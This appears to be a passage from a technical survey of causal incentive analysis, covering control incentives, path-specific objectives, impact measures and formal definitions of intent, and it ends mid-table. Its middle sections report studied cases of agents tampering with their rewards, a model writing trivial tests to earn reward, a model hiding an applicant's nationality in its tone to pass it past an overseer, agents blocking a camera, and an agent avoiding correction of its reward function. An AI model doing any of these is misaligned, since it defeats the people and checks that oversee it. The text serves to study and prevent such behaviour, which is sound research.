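The first copy can affect $X$ only in ways that some real decision would. In the bankruptcy example, it can choose between a 30% and a 90% chance that the company fails. With full control, the system could make the failure certain and always be right, but no answer it can give does that.

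### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision $D$ admits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. $X$ can be the utility node itself, so in the recommender's graph both agitation and clicks meet the condition.

The proof that the criterion is sound has two cases. If there is no directed path from $D$ to $X$, the decision cannot affect $X$, so $X_d = X$ for every $d$, and giving $X$ the value it would have had under $d$ changes nothing. If there is no directed path from $X$ to any utility node, changing $X$ cannot change utility. In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, so the expectations are equal in every context. The argument works for any policy, optimal or not.

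To prove completeness, take any graph with a path $D \to Z_1 \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later node on the path copy its predecessor, and set all other variables to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. Under the alternative decision 0, $X$ would be 0. Setting $X$ to 0 while the agent still chooses 1 reduces utility from 1 to 0, so this model has an ICI on $X$.

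This proof is much shorter than the one for response incentives because influence travels only along the arrows, while information can also travel against them. It also doesn't require deleting useless observations first, because arrows from observations lead into the decision, and a directed path that starts at the decision can never return to it.

A graph that admits an ICI on $X$ also admits value of control for $X$, since the second half of the path leads from $X$ to utility. In this sense, Everitt and colleagues call the ICI a refinement of value of control, restricted to variables the agent can influence. In an individual model, however, $X$ can have an ICI but no value of control. This happens in the copying model above because the agent already gets the highest possible utility.

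The criteria can diverge widely, as the calorie program shows. Suppose its inputs are the step count, the distance estimate and the tracker's firmware. The firmware depends on the tracker designer's skill, and exercise makes the user's gym clothes dirty. The graph then admits the following.

| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | yes | yes | no |
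| Step count | yes | yes | no |
| Distance estimate | no | no | no |
| Dirty gym clothes | yes | no | no |
| Designer's skill | no | yes | no |
| Fitness | not applicable | yes | yes |

Seeing dirty gym clothes would help the program, because they are evidence of exercise that the step count may have missed, but making them dirty by other means would not make anyone fitter. Learning about the designer would not help, because the program already knows the firmware, although a more skilful designer would have made a better tracker. Fitness is the only variable in the table that the recommended calorie intake affects, so an ICI is possible only on fitness.

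### What a path does and does not establish

If no path runs from the decision through $X$ to utility, the agent has no ICI on $X$, whatever the model's probabilities and payoffs. Such a path makes an ICI possible but does not guarantee one, as the recommender and its variant illustrate.

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to train agents not to follow multi-step plans that earn reward in ways their designers never intended. The method gives each action two rewards, one for its immediate result and one for an overseer's approval, and ignores later rewards. The paper's theorem states that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximize its total reward over time, "has a control incentive" on all the states and rewards that follow an action. An agent trained with MONA has one only on the next state and the two rewards for the current action.

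The proof relies on the path criterion, so it shows only that the graphs admit these incentives. If every reward were constant, neither agent would have any of them. But the theorem also states that the new agent has no ICI on later states and rewards. This holds in every model with that graph, and it is the part the training method depends on.

The recommender examples suggest that a model usually has an ICI when its graph admits one, though perhaps a negligible one. If agitation adds $k$ clicks instead of 4, the agent has an ICI on agitation for every value of $k$ except 0. The variant lacks an ICI only because the effects on its two groups of users cancel exactly. If 51% of users clicked more when agitated and 49% clicked less, the average effect would be 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 2 = 0.04 clicks, and the agent would have an ICI again. Carey says it is still unknown how often models in general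 have the incentives their graphs admit, and that the answer might come from an argument like the one showing that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models.

### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one of them can depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with the combination 9-9. The agent chooses the two digits one after the other and gets utility 1 if the lock opens. If the first digit is 9, the agent has an ICI on the second, because replacing its 9 with any other digit would reduce utility from 1 to 0. If the first digit is 8, no second digit can open the lock, so the agent has no ICI on the second digit.

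So we have to specify which policies we consider for the other decisions. The ICI on the second digit exists whenever the agent chooses the first digit optimally, but not under every policy for the first digit. The weakest claim is that an ICI exists under at least one policy for the other decisions, optimal or not. We can rule out even this by treating the other decisions as chance nodes and applying the path criterion to the remaining decision. If there is no path through $X$, no policies for the other decisions can create an ICI on $X$.

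This guarantee may fail if one of the chance nodes is really another agent that adapts to the first agent's policy. The policy can then have effects that no arrow in the diagram represents.

### Variables that move together

Checking variables one at a time can miss an incentive. Suppose a decision $D$ is 0 or 1, two variables $X_1$ and $X_2$ both copy it, and utility is $U = \max(X_1, X_2)$. For example, an agent might send the same request by email and by text message, and get what it wants if at least one arrives. The optimal decision is $D = 1$, which gives $U = 1$.

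If $X_1$ alone took the value it would have had under $D = 0$, utility would still be $\max(0, 1) = 1$, so there is no ICI on $X_1$. The same holds for $X_2$. But if both took their $D = 0$ values, utility would be $\max(0, 0) = 0$. The agent's utility therefore depends entirely on these two variables, but the incentive appears only when we consider them together.

Carey therefore defines the ICI for a set of variables $\mathbf{W}$ by replacing $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ with $\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{W}_d}$. The graph admits an ICI on $\mathbf{W}$ if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through at least one variable in $\mathbf{W}$.

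Checking only the largest set is not enough either. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ both copy the decision as before, but utility is $X_1 - X_2$. Utility is then 0 whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. An agent that chooses 1 would get −1 if only $X_1$ changed to 0, and an agent that chooses 0 would get 1 if only $X_1$ changed to 1. Even if the agent randomizes, its average utility would change, so there is an ICI on $X_1$, and by the same reasoning on $X_2$. But changing both together always leaves utility at 0, so there is no ICI on the pair. When the model's functions are known, a designer concerned about a group of variables should check every subset. If the graph has no path from the decision to utility through any of the variables, this check is unnecessary because no subset has an ICI.

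Carey and colleagues also warn that the absence of an ICI on a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose provoking posts get extra clicks by holding the user's attention, and they also agitate the user, but the agitation adds no clicks. The recommender then has an ICI on attention and none on agitation. It will still show provoking posts, and users will become as agitated as they would if agitation had produced the clicks.

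## Side effects and objectives that remove a control incentive

The recommender from the background section agitates its users because agitated users click more. Its designers could penalize agitation, but then they would have to decide how bad each degree of agitation is. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes avoiding this by giving the agent credit only for the clicks its posts would earn if they had no effect on the user's mood.

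### Path-specific objectives

The designers first name the variable $X$ that they don't want the agent to use as a means, which here is agitation. They then choose a baseline decision $\bar d$, such as showing plain posts, and work out what value $X$ would take under it. Finally, they score each decision by the utility it would produce if $X$ had that value. The agent's task becomes

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{X_{\bar d}}],$$

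where $\mathcal{U}_{X_{\bar d}}$ is the nested counterfactual from the background section. This is a *path-specific objective*, because it ignores every effect of the decision that runs through $X$.

Plain posts leave the user calm, so the baseline value of agitation is zero. Plain posts then score 3 and provoking posts score 2, so the agent switches to plain posts. No directed path leads from the decision through the user's actual agitation to the new score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on agitation. The recommender now gets 3 clicks instead of 6. Farquhar and Carey's team expect such losses because the original reward left out something the designers care about.

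In problems with several steps, the objective must also exclude indirect effects on the chosen variable. If provoking posts kept users online longer and long sessions agitated them, the agent could still agitate users by prolonging their sessions. The designers would have to exclude this effect on agitation too, but could still reward the agent for the extra clicks that longer sessions bring directly.

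Carey describes the redesigned recommender as maximizing "hypothetical clicks", the clicks users would have made if they had seen inert posts that did not change their opinions. The agent still has an ICI on hypothetical clicks, so it has a reason to find posts that people like. But someone has to estimate these clicks, because they are a cross-world quantity that logs of real clicks don't contain.

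### Delicate variables and the choice of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since there may be no ethical ranking of beliefs for a designer to write down. In other cases a ranking exists but does not help. For example, the law may forbid a trader to deliberately influence a market price in either direction, and an agent that can rewrite its own reward function can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.

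Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. The paper compares a variable that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which is delicate because it comes apart if someone presses the right spots, and stable because it survives clumsy handling and even use as a mallet.

There are three ways to set the baseline, and they require different knowledge:

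- A *policy baseline* simulates how the variable would develop under a trusted policy. This is the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the variable normally changes, so the designers need to know its natural course.
- A *fixed state* holds the variable at its present value. The designers only have to record that value, but they should expect it to change little.

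The baseline value must not depend on the agent's decision, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

The choice of baseline makes no difference in the original recommender, because agitation adds 4 clicks to either kind of post. Suppose instead that plain posts get 3 clicks from anyone, while provoking posts get 2 from a calm user and 6 from an agitated one. If the baseline is a calm user, the agent picks plain posts, which get 3 clicks rather than 2. If the baseline is a recommender that picks posts at random, the user is agitated half the time, and provoking posts average (2 + 6)/2 = 4 clicks. The agent then picks provoking posts and agitates everyone, even though it has no ICI on agitation under either baseline.

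Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the fixed state with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, it arrives late and earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. If the objective holds the person's position fixed, the short route earns nothing while the person is on the path, so the agent takes the long route. If the person has already fallen in, the agent takes the short route.

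This flexibility also lets the agent benefit from its own accidents. The experimenters made a version of the agent act at random one time in ten, so it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then deliberately took the short route. It scored 1.43 on average, or 0.9 when pushing carried a penalty of 11. With the same penalty, the ordinary agent would score 10 − 11 = −1.

### Impact incentives

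Now suppose the direct appeal of provoking posts in the original recommender rises from 2 to 5. With agitation fixed at zero, provoking posts score 5 and plain posts still score 3, so the agent shows provoking posts. These posts agitate the user, so agitation is no longer stable, even though it adds nothing to the agent's score.

Carey introduced the *impact incentive* to describe such cases. It requires a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$, and a threshold $c > 0$. A model has an impact incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, there is a setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables for which

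$$\delta\big(X_\pi(\varepsilon),\, X_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c,$$

where $X_\pi$ is the value of $X$ when the agent follows $\pi$. Let the baseline policy show plain posts, and let the distance be the absolute difference in agitation. Every optimal policy for the path-specific objective then moves agitation from 0 to 1, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. If the baseline policy showed provoking posts, there would be none.

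A graph with a single decision admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if $X$ and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) also requires a path from the decision to utility that passes through $X$, whereas an impact incentive can arise when the decision reaches $X$ and utility by separate paths. Under the path-specific objective, the decision has separate arrows to agitation and to the score, so the graph admits an impact incentive on agitation but not an ICI.

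The criterion is sound. If $X$ is not downstream of the decision, it has the same value under every policy, so the distance is zero. If no utility node is downstream of the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, which is at distance zero from itself. To show that the criterion is also complete, let the decision be 0 or 1 and copy it along both paths. The only optimal choice is then 1, which makes $X = 1$, while a baseline policy that chooses 0 makes $X = 0$.

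### Impact measures

An *impact measure* is a penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline. The agent then maximizes the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U} - \lambda\, \delta(X_\pi, X_{\pi'}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the recommender with the more appealing provoking posts, those posts bring 5 + 4 = 9 actual clicks and plain posts bring 3. The baseline is a calm user, so an agitated user costs the agent $\lambda$.

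| Penalty $\lambda$ | Score of provoking posts | Score of plain posts | What agitation adds to the score | Posts the agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 4 | Provoking |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Provoking |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 | Provoking |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | −3 | Plain |

A penalty of 4 cancels the clicks that agitation brings, which in this model gives the same scores as the path-specific objective. The ICI disappears, but the agent still agitates the user. The penalty has to exceed 6 for the agent to keep the user calm, and then the agent has an ICI again. At a penalty of 7 it shows plain posts and scores 3, but if the user were as agitated as after provoking posts, it would score 3 + 4 − 7 = 0. The agent now controls agitation to keep it low. Carey notes that impact measures generally have this effect when a policy would otherwise disturb the variable.

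If designers worry that a recommender will manipulate people's opinions, Carey recommends a path-specific objective, which leaves users free to discover new interests. If they want the recommender to protect users from extremist content made by others, they need an impact measure, because only an impact measure gives the agent a reason to resist outside influences. But an agent with such a reason may also resist changes that users would welcome.

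Impact measures compare what happened with what would have happened under the baseline policy, so they also involve cross-world quantities. Designers can avoid this by comparing the variable's overall distribution under the two policies, which they can measure by experiment. This is a weaker safeguard because individual changes can cancel out. If half the users are agitated under the baseline policy, a recommender that calmed them and agitated the other half would leave the distribution unchanged.

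### Experiments on recommenders

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation that David Krueger and others had built. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Small neural networks learned to predict which articles users would click, and every ten steps the most successful networks replaced the least successful. Ordinary training therefore favoured networks that made users' tastes more predictable.

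The experimenters treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as a legitimate aim. They scored the networks under three baselines, which assumed that preferences had stayed at their initial values, followed a simple rule, or developed under random recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably changing loyalty. The random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the other two. Each baseline added less than 15% to training time.

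Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they showed the same topics repeatedly. Preferences in this simulation are unstable, just as agitation is in the example where provoking posts are more appealing.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) includes preference shifts in the recommender's objective. The simulated users start with similar preferences, which can move towards either of two regions where choices are less random and engagement is therefore easier to obtain. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize only long-term engagement. For another, they added two measures to the objective with equal weight: how much users would have valued the same items with their initial preferences, and how much they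 would have valued them with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Training objective | Actual engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximized long-term engagement got the highest engagement by showing people items that had no value under their original preferences. Adding the two measures to the objective reduced engagement by about 30% and kept preferences much closer to both baselines. The objective still includes actual engagement, so the graph still admits an instrumental control incentive on preferences. The recommender that maximized only immediate engagement also shifted preferences, though less.

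These figures assume that the designers can train on the real users. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders on a model of the users learned from past recommendations and choices. When they tested these recommenders on the "real" simulated users, the extra measures reduced engagement from 6.40 to 5.48 and raised the sum of the three measures from 3.36 to 15.52. So the method can tolerate some error about how preferences change. But it requires an assumption about how people's choices reveal their preferences, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting where manipulating users increases engagement.

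### Reward tampering

An agent that learns from rewards may be able to tamper with the process that produces them, a problem called *reward tampering*. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The function is corrected if the agent passes the user, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. A standard optimal agent sets the function to reward both objects and then collects both.

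Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future times, so it gains from changing $\Theta_t$. Under a proposed remedy, *current-reward-function optimization*, the agent instead maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. It judges all future states by its current reward function, so it gets no credit for what a different function would award. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective that treats the reward function as delicate and fixes it at its present state.

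Changing the reward function also changes what the agent does later. If the agent takes this into account, it avoids the user to preserve its present function, and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would keep pursuing its present function whatever happens, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction, and gathers diamonds.

The second agent is easier to correct, but it may waste effort, for instance by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. The conclusion that it has no ICI on the function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on later reward functions. If other people could read the function, the agent might have an incentive to change it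 to persuade them that it would cooperate.

Another design evaluates the agent with the reward function that would have resulted had it followed a fixed safe policy. In the example, this policy walks to the user and stays there, so the agent can predict the correction and pursue diamonds from the start. The designers must supply the safe policy, and the agent must learn how users update the reward function. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

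### Decoupled approval

When the reward comes from a supervisor, the agent may tamper with the supervisor's feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, prevent an action from improving its own evaluation. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to evaluate the other. It learns only from that evaluation.

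Suppose the supervisor scores working as 1 and pressing a button as 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. A decoupled agent that takes each action half the time presses the button equally often whichever action it asks about, which adds 5 to both scores on average. Working then scores 6 and pressing scores 5, so the agent learns to work.

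The agent's own policy supplies the comparison, so the method doesn't need a forecast of how the world would develop under a baseline. But it assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. This assumption fails if the agent can persuade the supervisor to approve of button-pressing in particular.

The experimenters tested the method in a 3D simulation where agents collect apples. The simulation stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback an agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

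| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Immediate approval, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Immediate approval, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ideal agent whose feedback is tamper-proof | 6% | 14.8 |

The ideal agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate measures accidents. The decoupled agent tampered no more often, and its return was about 7% lower. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came with the switch to immediate approval. The approval-trained agent without decoupling tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. The detector failed because it did not recognise the small steps in which the agent learned to move the blocks.

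The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had learned the value of each action from the true rewards, so Uesato and colleagues tested feedback that was accurate but vulnerable to tampering. A human supervisor might also give inaccurate feedback.

### Myopic optimization with approval

The training method in *MONA*, which the previous section introduced, also uses immediate approval. It needs no baseline for any particular variable, but the overseer must be able to predict how much an action will help later.

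In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better code, although both methods used the same reward function for each step.

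In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The experimenters made nationality predict the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

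The problem returned when the experimenters replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of a model finish the task. The agent learned to pass nationality to this copy through the tone of its summary. Approval now depended on the summary's effects, so the action again had a causal path to the reward through the hidden message.

The third experiment measured tampering with a camera. An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees the box fall in. The agent can earn 2, minus 0.01 for each step, by blocking the camera with one box so that it can push in two. Using the original experiment's published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led to camera blocking in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were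 0% and 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilot runs, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the result is stronger evidence that a poor overseer hurts performance than that the agent is safe.

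Even with a good overseer, MONA keeps an agent from learning strategies whose merits the overseer cannot foresee. *MONA* cites move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, the paper advises against using the method on the AI systems of early 2025, whose risks it describes as limited.

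A MONA agent can also still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, because it has an ICI on approval. Designers might respond by treating the overseer's beliefs as delicate, but an objective that ignored every effect through the overseer's observations would remove the agent's reason to inform the overseer along with its reason to deceive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, in an analysis of human override, that honest information and manipulation both reach the overseer's decision through those observations.

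## What an agent intends to bring about

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on agitation means that the recommender's clicks depend on how agitated its users become. It does not establish whether the recommender shows provoking posts rather than plain ones because they agitate users. A principal needs to know that reason to understand what the agent is working towards, and a court needs to know it to assign blame. Researchers have tried to define it as *intention*. Their definitions all compare the agent's policy with an alternative. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good had the outcome been certain anyway.

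### Trolley problems

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) aims to explain how people judge one another's actions. In one example, a general's attack kills civilians. The general may have accepted the deaths as a side effect of reaching a military objective, or may have intended them as a means of demoralizing the enemy.

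Their definition starts from an influence diagram and its optimal policy. They first find the *best foreseen outcome*, the assignment of values to all the nodes that maximizes utility times probability under that policy. They then look for a smallest set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. The agent intends those nodes to have their foreseen values.

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Saving the five is worth 5 and the man's death is worth −1. The agent still throws the switch if we remove the nodes for the man, but not if we remove the nodes for the five, because then throwing it would only kill the man. The agent therefore intends to save the five, and does not intend to hit or kill the man. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track,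 and only the collision with the man stops the trolley. Now the agent intends to hit him, but still does not intend to kill him, because it would throw the switch even if he survived the collision.

The definition applies to whole plans. If an agent turns a trolley towards five people because it plans to turn it again, onto an empty track, it does not intend to hit them.

In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) finds the idea of removing a node ambiguous and proposes keeping the node but preventing it from taking its foreseen value.

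### Making the outcome certain

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use structural causal models and hold outcomes fixed instead of removing them. Let $\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_\pi}$ be the agent's utility when the variables $\mathbf{Z}$ take the values they would have under the policy $\pi$. An agent that follows $\pi$ *intends to affect* $X$ if some set $\mathbf{Z}$ containing $X$ satisfies

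$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le \max_{\pi' \in \text{REF}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_\pi}],$$

and no proper subset of $\mathbf{Z}$ does. REF is a *reference set* of alternatives. Once the variables in $\mathbf{Z}$ have the values that $\pi$ would give them, the agent has no further reason to prefer $\pi$.

The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons for an action. Suppose Louis plants a bomb that will kill his cousin Rufus and Rufus's companion Sibella. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to him and Sibella's is worth nothing, he intends only Rufus's death. If each death is worth 50, he would still plant the bomb even if one of them were certain to die anyway, because he would get 100 with the bomb and 50 without it. Doing nothing would yield 100 only if both deaths were certain, so the smallest set contains both deaths, and Louis intends both.

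The result also depends on the reference set. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school or clinic he supports at 1 and pays 1 in overhead for any programme. He chooses a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8, over one with 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6. If the reference set contains the rejected programme, Daniel intends only to support schools, because if the 5 schools were guaranteed, he could switch to that programme and get 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both, because doing nothing would be worth 5 if only the schools were guaranteed and 4 if only the clinics were, both less than 8, but 9 if both were guaranteed.

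Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a reference set of alternatives. This is usually a default such as doing nothing, but they sometimes add the choice that society considers moral. For example, someone who saves one person instead of two to avoid ruining a pair of new shoes counts as intending to protect the shoes only if the reference set includes saving two. A principal could likewise add the policy it would have preferred.

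Minimality can exclude an outcome that the agent clearly wants. Suppose a student loses 1 unit of utility by studying, which brings good grades worth 10 and, through the grades, a job worth 10. If the grades were certain, the job would follow, and not studying would yield 20 instead of 19. The grades alone therefore satisfy the condition. The job alone does not, because not studying would yield only 10 if just the job were certain. Under the definition, then, the student does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring and assigning the grades' value of 10 to it instead. The job and the accomplishment then form a minimal set.

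The definition so far identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to take. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent *intends to bring about* a value of a variable it intends to affect if that value is possible under its action and no other possible value has higher expected utility.

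### Outcomes in particular settings

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define what it means for an agent in a SCIM to intend an outcome. In their simplest example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, which also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is 100 and the garage is worth 20, so the fire earns him 80. If the payout were certain without a fire, leaving the garage alone would earn him 100, so he intends to collect the payout. If the car were certain to be destroyed, leaving the garage alone would still earn him nothing, so he does not intend to destroy the car, although he knows that he will.

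In the full definition, a *setting* $\mathbf{e}$ is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. An agent that follows $\pi$ *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf{O}$ in the setting $\mathbf{e}$ if three conditions hold:

- There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $\mathbf{O}$, and for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ there is a set of settings. The sets for the variables in $\mathbf{O}$ all include $\mathbf{e}$.
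- Some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ in the reference set satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}]$. On the right, each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the value that $\pi$ would give it, but only in the settings chosen for that variable. The symbol $\mathbf{W}$ stands for all these choices of settings.
- The condition would fail with fewer variables or fewer settings.

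Alice's donation to charity shows why the definition needs the larger set $\mathbf{Y}$. She gives because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 and the donation costs 3, so that giving has a net worth of 3 and no single benefit would justify it. If one benefit were guaranteed even without the donation, keeping the money would be worth 2, which is still less than giving. If two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 4, which is more than giving. Every benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends each of them. The charity also sends her a newsletter that she does not care about. Adding the newsletter to a pair makes the set larger than necessary, so she does not intend to receive it.

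The choice of settings matters for a robot surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation. Suppose the operation succeeds in a fifth of the settings and the patient's life is worth 1, so operating is worth 0.2. If the patient were certain to survive in those settings even without the operation, not operating would also be worth 0.2, so the robot intends the patient to survive in them. Fixing the patient's death in the other settings isn't needed to make the two options equal, so minimality excludes those settings and the robot does not intend the death.

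### Best outcomes and actual causes

Ward and colleagues find two faults in the requirement that an agent intends only the best possible outcome. Under this requirement, an agent may count as intending something it cannot influence, and it may not count as intending the outcome for which it chose its policy.

Ward and colleagues illustrate both their definition and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's with a video recommender whose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. Suppose one user in ten falls asleep whatever the recommender shows, which earns it 5. The others watch addictive videos, which earns it 1 each, and ignore dull ones. The recommender shows addictive videos and averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 per user. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends users to fall asleep and does not intend them to watch, because it intends to affect what users do and earns the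 most when they fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends users to watch in the settings where they stay awake. The minimality condition excludes the other settings, because dull videos would have earned just as much there.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed that their definition works poorly for actions whose outcomes depend on chance. They suggest that someone who buys a lottery ticket *hopes* to win the top prize, and that a definition of hoping might include all reasonably good outcomes.

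Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. An actual cause makes a difference to the outcome, though sometimes only when we hold some other facts fixed. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it had she not thrown, her throw is still an actual cause because the bottle would have survived if neither had thrown. The proof shows that the outcome would have been different under the alternative policy, even without holding other facts fixed. If the alternative had led to the same outcome in some setting, making the outcome certain there would have changed nothing, and minimality would have excluded that setting.

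Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own model. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him and is so nervous that he loses control and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian is someone else, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. The converse of the theorem is false, because Bob's fire was an actual cause of the damage to Alice's car but he did not intend the damage.

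### Additive and subtractive intent

The test gives the alternative policy an effect that it would normally lack. Carey calls this *additive* intent and introduces a *subtractive* version, which takes the effect away from the policy the agent chose. Let $\pi$ be the chosen policy and $\pi'$ an alternative with lower expected utility. For a minimal set $\mathbf{Z}$ containing the variable in question, the conditions are

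$$\text{additive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}], \qquad \text{subtractive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi'}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}].$$

In the original recommender, provoking posts get 6 clicks and plain posts get 3. Plain posts would get 7 clicks if the user were agitated, which is at least the 6 from provoking posts, so the recommender has additive intent on agitation. Provoking posts would get 2 clicks if the user were calm, which is at most the 3 from plain posts, so the recommender also has subtractive intent.

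If the direct appeal of provoking posts rises from 2 to 5, they bring 9 clicks. Plain posts with an agitated user still bring only 7. With a calm user, provoking posts bring 5 clicks and plain posts bring 3. The recommender would choose provoking posts in either case, so it has neither kind of intent on agitation. It still has an ICI, because without the agitation it would lose 4 of its 9 clicks.

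The two versions can disagree when agitation affects the two kinds of post differently. The table adds two such models. In the first, which the previous section used to compare baselines, agitation increases clicks only on provoking posts. In the second, users click 6 times if the posts are provoking or the users are agitated for any reason, and 3 times otherwise.

| Model | Plain, calm | Provoking, agitated | Plain, agitated | Provoking, calm | ICI | Additive | Subtractive |
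|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
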